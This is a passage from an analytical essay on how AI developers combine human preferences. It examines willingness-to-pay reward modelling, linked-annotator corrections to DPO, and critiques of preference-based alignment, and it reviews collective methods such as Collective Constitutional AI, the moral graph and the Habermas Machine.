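1. Take two models that give different answers to only two requests. The first model has the better answer to one request, and the second model has the better answer to the other.
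2. Imagine two people who agree about which answer is better in both cases. One cares more about the first request and so prefers the first model. The other cares more about the second request and prefers the second model.
3. Both people give identical comparisons, so any algorithm that sees only those comparisons must choose the same model for both. It is wrong for one of them.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the two people would continue to agree on every comparison.

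The result covers only comparisons between answers to the same request, so it is narrower than the paper's claim about ordinal data in general. A choice between the two whole models is also ordinal, and it would reveal which request matters more to the person. Whitfill and Slocum use such choices to test their method, but they estimate that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two real chatbots.

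The Bradley–Terry model could in principle infer how strongly people prefer one answer to another from how consistently they choose it, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that consistency is different from importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct health advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so they don't show how consistent people are.

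### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for a price. An annotator picks the better answer and then states the most they would spend to get it instead of the worse one. If the price were any higher, they would rather keep the money. The developer trains the reward model so that the gap between two scores matches the stated payment, by minimising

(r(better) − r(worse) − payment)²

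With enough accurate payments, training on this objective finds the model the person likes best. The researchers adapt DPO in the same way.

Five annotators, some undergraduates and others freelancers with experience of labelling language-model answers, gave more than 25,000 judgements on pairs from Anthropic's public dataset and Chatbot Arena. The work paid about $15 an hour. Stating a payment reportedly made each judgement take about 6 to 10 percent longer. Some judgements in the published dataset are in money, and others use a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit.

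The main test was whether payments predict which model a person prefers overall. The researchers constructed pairs of models that differed on only three requests, few enough for an annotator to judge each model as a whole. Annotators compared the answers, stated their payments, and then chose between the two models. Across 401 cases, the payment method selected the preferred model 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 of these cases. A tie between the models counted as a success for both methods.

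Whitfill and Slocum then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real judgements:

| Test | With payments | With choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the preferred model, all 401 cases | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Selects the preferred model, 48 disagreements | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Ranks the preferred answer higher after fine-tuning | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 56.7% | 52.8% |
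| The same, where the better answer had better substance | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| The same, where the better answer had better style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The first test is the paper's strongest evidence. It shows that hired annotators can state prices that fit their own later choices, so those prices contain information about how much they care. But the researchers piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

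The fine-tuning results are much weaker. Both models ranked answers barely better than a coin toss, and both lost more than 94 percent of their contests on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The researchers describe the result as almost 55 percent more wins, but they give no margin of error. The figures also depend heavily on how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. At one setting, the payment method ranked 65 percent of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO ranked 50 percent correctly. At another, both ranked only 34 percent correctly. When the researchers weighted pairs by payment, the payment method did better at all three settings they tried.

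In a simulation with a reward model in place of human annotators, training on the reward model's exact score gaps gave a 50 percent higher average reward than training on its choices. This shows the benefit of perfect information about preference intensity, without human error.

### Money as a common unit

Whitfill and Slocum interpret their objective as the preference of one developer and say that they therefore do not face the social choice problem of combining different people's preferences. On this view, the annotators' job is to measure what the developer wants. When five annotators judged the same small set of comparisons, they agreed about 67 percent of the time, which suggests that their judgments were noisy or that they wanted different things.

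A developer who used payments to serve a divided public would be adding up different people's money. Write g for a person's gain in utility and m for the utility of one extra dollar to that person. For a small payment,

willingness to pay = g / m

An extra dollar usually matters less to richer people, so adding up payments favours them, as does testing whether winners could compensate losers. In the Pell Grant example, the sum of payments favours leaving the information out if an extra dollar matters more than five times as much to the low-income students as to the others.

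Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is always worth the same amount to a given person. This is reasonable for payments of a few dollars, but it doesn't imply that a dollar is worth as much to a rich student as to a poor one. Caradonna and Raines quote a 1974 warning from the economist Paul Samuelson about money-metric utility, which measures how well off people are by the income they would need at fixed prices. Samuelson called adding up such measures to judge social welfare a "perversion" and wrote that "any such temptation should be resisted". Payments for chatbot answers are a different measure, but adding them up also counts everyone's dollar equally.

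The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of experiments to argue that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. If everyone overstated every payment by the same factor, the ranking of models would stay the same. A bias that varies by topic would do more harm, for instance if annotators named high prices for safer answers because that seemed responsible. Collecting real money would discourage exaggeration, but it would also give annotators with little money a reason to bid low.

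The researchers divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, so that everyone's payments have the same spread. This removes the effect of wealth if a rich annotator offers ten times as much for everything. But an annotator with ten times as much at stake in everything would produce the same data, and the division removes that difference too. Ignoring it is a value judgement when annotators answer on their own behalf.

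Whitfill and Slocum justify this step by the fact that rescaling a utility function leaves the preference unchanged, but that doesn't justify it when a developer adds up several people's utilities. The spread also depends on which comparisons each annotator judged, and no two annotators in the training data judged the same one. Someone who received more medical questions than the others might have a larger spread, so rescaling would shrink each of their payments more.

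Dividing by the spread also limits exaggeration without preventing it. Suppose an annotator's honest payments on four comparisons are 5, 5, −5 and −5, where a minus sign means they prefer the second answer. After division, each has a size of 1. If the annotator instead reports 50 for the first comparison, its size becomes 2.2, while the other three shrink to 0.22. The annotator gains influence over one comparison by losing influence over the others, much as a voter with a fixed budget does.

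### Linking answers to one person

Developers can also learn more from ordinary choices by recording which ones came from the same annotator. The two populations that cared only about length or only about formality show why. Suppose each person makes two comparisons:

- a long, formal answer against a short, casual one
- a long, casual answer against a short, formal one.

People who care about length choose either two long answers or two short ones, while people who care about formality choose either two formal answers or two casual ones. Each comparison alone splits 50–50 in both populations, but linking each person's two choices distinguishes the populations. Ge and colleagues prove that two linked comparisons per person can reveal the full distribution of preferences, again assuming that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude.

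Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct DPO. Suppose half of the annotators value A 2 units above B and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. A wins 69 percent of comparisons. DPO treats this as the behaviour of one typical person and infers a gap of 0.8, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as gaps grow. A better approximation adds a term for the variance, V, of the gap across people:

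share choosing A ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × V

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and σ″ measures how sharply it bends at that point. In the example, V is 1 and the formula predicts 68.6 percent, close to the true 69. Fitting it to the data therefore gives a gap of about 1.

V can be estimated from answers that are linked to the person who gave them, but not from anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues prove that most practical estimation methods fail on anonymous data. If the same person made the comparison twice, they would choose A both times in 51 percent of cases, while two people drawn at random would both choose A in only 48 percent. The extra agreement shows how much people differ from one another. Annotators don't have to repeat questions, because the researchers train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person, then use it to predict how someone would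 answer the same comparison twice.

The correction is approximate and gets less accurate as people disagree more. If half of the annotators prefer A by 3 units and half prefer B by 1, A wins 61 percent of comparisons. At the true average gap of 1 unit in A's favour, the corrected formula gives 55 percent and the uncorrected one gives 73. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a middling response, while the corrected version shifted towards the responses with the highest average reward. The correction worked better when the researchers made it stronger than the theoretically recommended level.

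Recovering the average reward exactly takes much more information. Shirali and colleagues show that it is possible if the developer knows all the types of user and someone of each type judges every comparison. Training then uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. For three types with utility gaps g₁, g₂ and g₃ between A and B, the odds that they all choose A instead of all choosing B are

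exp(g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

because the odds for separate choices multiply. The logarithm of these odds, divided by three, is the average gap.

Suppose two types prefer B by 1 unit each and the third prefers A by 3. A has the higher average reward but wins only 49.7 percent of pooled choices. All three types agree about 9 percent of the time, and they choose A in 73 percent of those cases. These are odds of e to 1, so the log odds are 1, and dividing by the three types gives the correct average gap of one third. But the method discards the other 91 percent of the data. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any training objective of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

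The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The share of test cases in which the trained reward model agreed with the true average reward rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. For models trained directly on preferences, it rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. To build the training set, the researchers kept drawing new simulated judgements of each pair until all three types of user agreed. The comparison doesn't account for the extra work this would require from human annotators.

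A more practical option is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses every judgement, but the developer must train and store several models and find out who belongs to which type, perhaps with a questionnaire. Knowing people's types also doesn't put the types' rewards on one scale. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine rewards as a social and policy question. For example, they note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

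### Few datasets keep disagreement visible

Public data rarely meet these conditions. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets in which several people had judged the same items and found that few keep each annotator's labels. Two of the four he examined were unusable for this purpose, because PRISM has only one participant rate each conversation and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without annotator identities. Unlike HelpSteer2, PRISM could still support the correction to DPO if it links several comparisons to the same participant.

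The largest usable dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of them. Annotators could call a tie, so some of these disagreements were mild. Even so, a developer who hired only one expert for each comparison would often have received a different verdict from a different expert.

Some of this disagreement may be carelessness, but experts and crowdworkers also differed when each group agreed internally. Jha found 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On 9.2 percent of these, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. These were probably the easier comparisons, so he treats the figure as a minimum.

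MultiPref has four judgements per comparison, which show that people disagree but can't show how much is at stake for each side. Whitfill and Slocum's data include a stated intensity for each judgement, but only one person's view of each training comparison. A developer who wanted to measure both disagreement and intensity would have to give the same comparisons to many identified people and ask each of them how much the difference matters.

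## Asking people for reasons and shared principles

Choices, ratings, payments and response times all measure what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for an AI system, however accurately a developer measures them. It proposes that people instead agree on standards for how the system should behave. Other researchers have built systems that collect principles, values or written opinions, but each system still needs a rule for combining different people's submissions.

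### The case against preferences

Some preferences come from a lack of information. In the Pell Grant example, a low-income student might prefer the answer that leaves out the grant because they wrongly believe they don't qualify. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people also adjust what they want to what is available. For example, a student who never expected to afford college may take little interest in advice about paying for it.

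Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone choosing between two careers may find neither better, without finding them equally good, but they have to pick one on a comparison form. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes everyone has a complete ranking of gambles. Some preferences are hostile, such as an angry user's wish for help hurting somebody.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers often misdescribe their data. Annotators usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to receive, so adding up their judgements doesn't measure anybody's welfare. If most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their labels will learn that it is harmless. They suggest giving more weight to the judgements of the people a harm affects, who often know more about it.

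The wording of the question therefore matters as well as the precision of the answer. In the Pell Grant example, 80 percent of the students reject the information when asked which answer they would rather read. Many of them might want it included if they were asked what a college adviser should tell students. Nobody would then need to work out whether a gain of 20 units outweighs a loss of 1. But this only works if the high-income students think about other people when they answer.

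### Standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should not presume to know what its user wants, should leave hard choices to the user, and should refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these standards and should settle on ones that nobody could reasonably reject, an approach philosophers call contractualism.

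Its main practical advantage is that people can agree on a standard without agreeing on a scale that ranks every outcome. The paper suggests that where people can't agree, each party could run its own system, provided this does little harm to others. Developers could also use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, to avoid constant negotiation.

Contractualism still requires comparing people, because whether someone can reasonably reject a standard depends partly on how much they would lose compared with everyone else. The paper gives the example of a person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first didn't wear one. It concludes from this rough comparison that the second person's preference should count for more.

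Another version of contractualism requires only that everyone gain relative to a fair starting point. As with the Nash product, the choice of starting point can determine the result. Relying on hypothetical agreement also gives a lot of power to whoever predicts what people would accept.

### Whether better preferences would be enough

Defenders of aggregation can reply that developers should use informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more. A student who learned that they qualified for the grant would want to read about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It doesn't help when people's values change for reasons other than learning, such as adopting a new way of life or adapting to an oppressive one. In those cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

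A related reply is to "launder" preferences by correcting them for biases. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that someone must first decide what counts as full information, or which choices result from addiction, and that preferences can't settle this. The objection is correct, but it applies to agreed standards too, since someone must decide which agreements were free and informed.

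A developer could exclude hostile preferences by counting only what people want for their own lives. But this would also exclude a parent's concern for a child, and distinguishing concern from malice requires a moral judgement. Incomplete preferences are easier to handle because a developer can leave some options unranked, as in Sen's partial comparability.

These replies narrow the disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want developers to collect preferences, as evidence of the values behind them, and an aggregationist can agree that a single choice is only evidence. They differ over whether there is one scale of social value to estimate. If there isn't, the alternative is a procedure that people accept as fair, and such a procedure has to handle disagreement somehow. The existing proposals do this in different ways:

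| Method | What people contribute | How the method combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Short principles, and votes on other people's | Multiplies the agreement rates of opinion groups and keeps the highest scores |
| Moral graph | Values, and judgements of which value is wiser | Takes a majority vote on each pair, then scores each value by its links |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions and criticisms | Predicts everyone's rankings of draft statements, then compares majorities |
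| Generative social choice | Free-form opinions | Picks a set of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size |

### Public votes on written principles

A company normally writes the principles for constitutional AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public to write them. The project joined Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and worked as follows:

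1. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements in Polis, an online deliberation tool, and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.
3. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant, offensive and unclear statements, which left 275.
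4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns.
5. The researchers scored each statement and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The score, called group-aware consensus, is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees. The last statement to qualify scored 0.723, which could come from about 85 percent agreement in both groups, or from 100 percent in one and 72.3 percent in the other.

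The score is more demanding than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. Suppose 90 percent of participants belong to the first of two groups, and 95 percent of that group but only 70 percent of the other agree with a statement. Then 92.5 percent of all participants agree, but the statement fails because its score is only 0.665 (0.95 × 0.70). The criticism does apply to minorities that the software doesn't recognise as a group. If 12 percent of each group rejects a statement, it scores 0.77 and passes. The score also depends on the number of groups. With five, a score of 0.723 would require about 94 percent agreement in each.

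The formula is a Nash product with groups in place of people. Because it multiplies shares of people, it needs no scale of utility, but it also counts a mild "agree" as much as a passionate one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others, but they did not weight them. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. These are often conflicts between the people each principle protects, so the model may end up making the comparisons between people that the vote avoided.

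### Linking values in a graph

High thresholds reward vague principles that hardly anyone would reject. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give the example "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" from the public constitution. Their alternative asks people what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. They tried it with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation:

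1. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do because she is considering an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about how the chatbot should respond. If the participant gave a slogan, it asked about their own experiences or about people they admired.
3. GPT-4 summarised the answers on a "values card", which lists what someone with that value would look for. One card about honesty, for example, lists doubts about a claim and the line between fact and speculation. The participant could edit the card.
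4. GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person had become wiser.
5. If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the first value to the second for that kind of situation.

The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 links. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. PageRank models a reader who keeps following links from one value to a wiser one and sometimes jumps to a value at random. A value's score is the share of time the reader spends on it.

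Suppose participants judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A. A and D each receive one link, so counting links would produce a tie between them. With the usual 85 percent chance of following a link, PageRank gives D 47 percent, A 34 percent and B 18 percent. D ranks above A because its link comes from a value that was itself judged wiser than another.

This also makes the score sensitive to duplicate cards. If A and D each improve on one other value, they tie, but splitting the value below A into two near-identical cards puts A ahead. The researchers merge duplicates, so the result depends on how well they merge them.

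Each story is about a single person whose values change, so voters don't have to compare one person's welfare with another's. But the majority vote on each link still counts every vote equally, and it assumes that there is a right answer about which values are wiser. Under that assumption, Condorcet's reasoning would support trusting the majority only if voters judged independently. Here they all react to stories that GPT-4 wrote to make the change seem plausible, and a persuasive story could mislead most of them in the same direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using real people's stories instead.

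Majority votes can also form a cycle. The researchers found only one small cycle and ignored its links. They found no agreed order for about 4 percent of conflicts, so they left those conflicts open. For disputes that are really about power, they suggest separate models or an ordinary vote.

### Group statements and slates

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for a statement that a group can endorse together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two versions of a Google DeepMind language model and tested it in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

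1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and the other predicted how each person would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings to select drafts to show the group.
4. The participants ranked these drafts themselves, and the same rule picked a winner.
5. Each person wrote a criticism of the winner. The system then produced revised statements and the group ranked those too.

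*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) names the Schulze method as the rule for combining rankings. The method starts from pairwise majorities and finds chains in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and so on. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. Option X ranks above option Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. A Condorcet winner always comes first, so the method picks blue in the group of five and B in the group of nine. In Young's example of a cycle, it gives the same ranking as Kemeny's rule. Adding copies of an option doesn't change the result, which is useful when a language model writes all the drafts.

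An earlier version of the system scored drafts by adding up people's predicted approval or by considering only the least satisfied person. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call it questionable to weigh one person's strength of preference against another's, and warn that people could exaggerate to gain influence. Using only rankings avoids both problems at the voting stage. People can still convey strength of feeling in the text by writing that something matters a great deal to them. This might help explain why the machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities extra weight after the criticisms.

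The revision stage also lets the system write a new draft if everyone dislikes part of every existing one. No voting rule can do this, because it only selects from a fixed set of options, such as blue, red and green for the group of five.

For larger populations, Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. People could check the statement at each level. But repeated rounds can give a minority control. If each stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 people could decide the outcome: six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A system that finds common ground at each stage would reduce this risk, so the quality of the early statements matters.

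Generative social choice produces several statements instead of one. According to *Habermolt* (2026), Fish and colleagues guarantee that the chosen set represents free-form opinions proportionally. Roughly, if a fifth of the population shares a view, one statement in a set of five should represent it. The set preserves disagreement that a single statement would hide, but it weights views by how many people hold them rather than by how much each person has at stake. A developer who wants one objective must still decide what a model should do when the statements conflict.

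### Effects on models and participants

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with principles from the public and the other with Anthropic's. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The reduction was particularly large for disability, which fits the public constitution's principle that responses should be accessible to people with disabilities. The models did equally well in mathematics and language understanding. Human raters found them about equally helpful, but preferred the model with Anthropic's principles on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant.

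The public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' own answers less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's demand for impartiality. People evidently don't want an assistant to repeat their views, which supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' distinction between a person's preferences and their standards for a role.

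None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph when they published it. Anthropic's later practice does not settle the question either, because it consulted experts and Claude models on its 2026 constitution, a very different panel from a sample of US adults.

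There is more evidence about whether participants accept the outcome. In the moral graph study, 89 percent thought their own value ended up in a fair position, and 75 percent said they gained respect for other participants. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, and their own method scored higher on every legitimacy question they considered relevant. But participants were judging a process and a diagram, and might feel differently about a model that gave them advice based on someone else's value.

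Seventy-five groups compared the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators, who had a financial incentive to write well. Participants preferred the machine's statements in 56 percent of choices. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) misreports this as a share of participants. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority view. Statements revised using people's criticisms beat the originals in 64 to 68 percent of choices. They also ranked higher than revisions by a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms, so the improvement didn't come only from the extra effort people had put in.

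Groups became less divided after using the machine, while people who only exchanged opinions did not. Support for the majority's position also rose, so the agreement is weaker evidence of success than it may seem. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't give participants any information about the topic, so a group can converge on a shared mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may itself conflict with deliberation. A developer who used the size of the agreement as a training target couldn't tell whether participants had been persuaded or had given in to social pressure.

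### Full-stack alignment

Edelman and colleagues extend the criticism of preferences to institutions. In their example, a person wants meaningful connection with others, a social media platform records this as daily active users, and its investors see quarterly revenue. An AI system could serve each organisation's goals perfectly and still leave the person scrolling compulsively. They propose "full-stack alignment", which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

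This would require "thick models of value", which represent why people want something as well as what they want. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, preference data contain only the two opposite rankings. A thick model would also include the first group's concern for finding the truth and the second's for safety and dignity, which gives the two sides something to discuss. Edelman and colleagues are equally critical of constitutions written as ordinary text, because vague principles need constant patching in new situations. Values cards are one of their examples of a thick model.

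They also point out that a developer could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing a few requires some idea of which values might be at stake. To learn whether a person values integrity, for instance, the developer has to ask about cases where being honest or keeping a promise means giving something up.

The proposal is less convincing as an answer to disagreement. A thick model is meant to separate values from addictions and passing fads by testing whether most people would recognise something as a legitimate value. The majority then judges which of a person's wishes count, so a religious minority or an unusual community could lose out. Knowing people's reasons may reveal a compromise or show that two values apply in different situations. When it doesn't, the developer still needs a threshold, a vote or a comparison of what each side would lose.

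Edelman and colleagues apply thick models to five areas, including AI agents that negotiate for people and democratic regulation, but they describe these models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their co-authors include people who built the moral graph and the Habermas Machine, so the experiments with those systems are not independent support. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models, one each on preferences, written principles and values cards, then ask people who took part in none of the exercises to judge how each model treats those who disagree with them.
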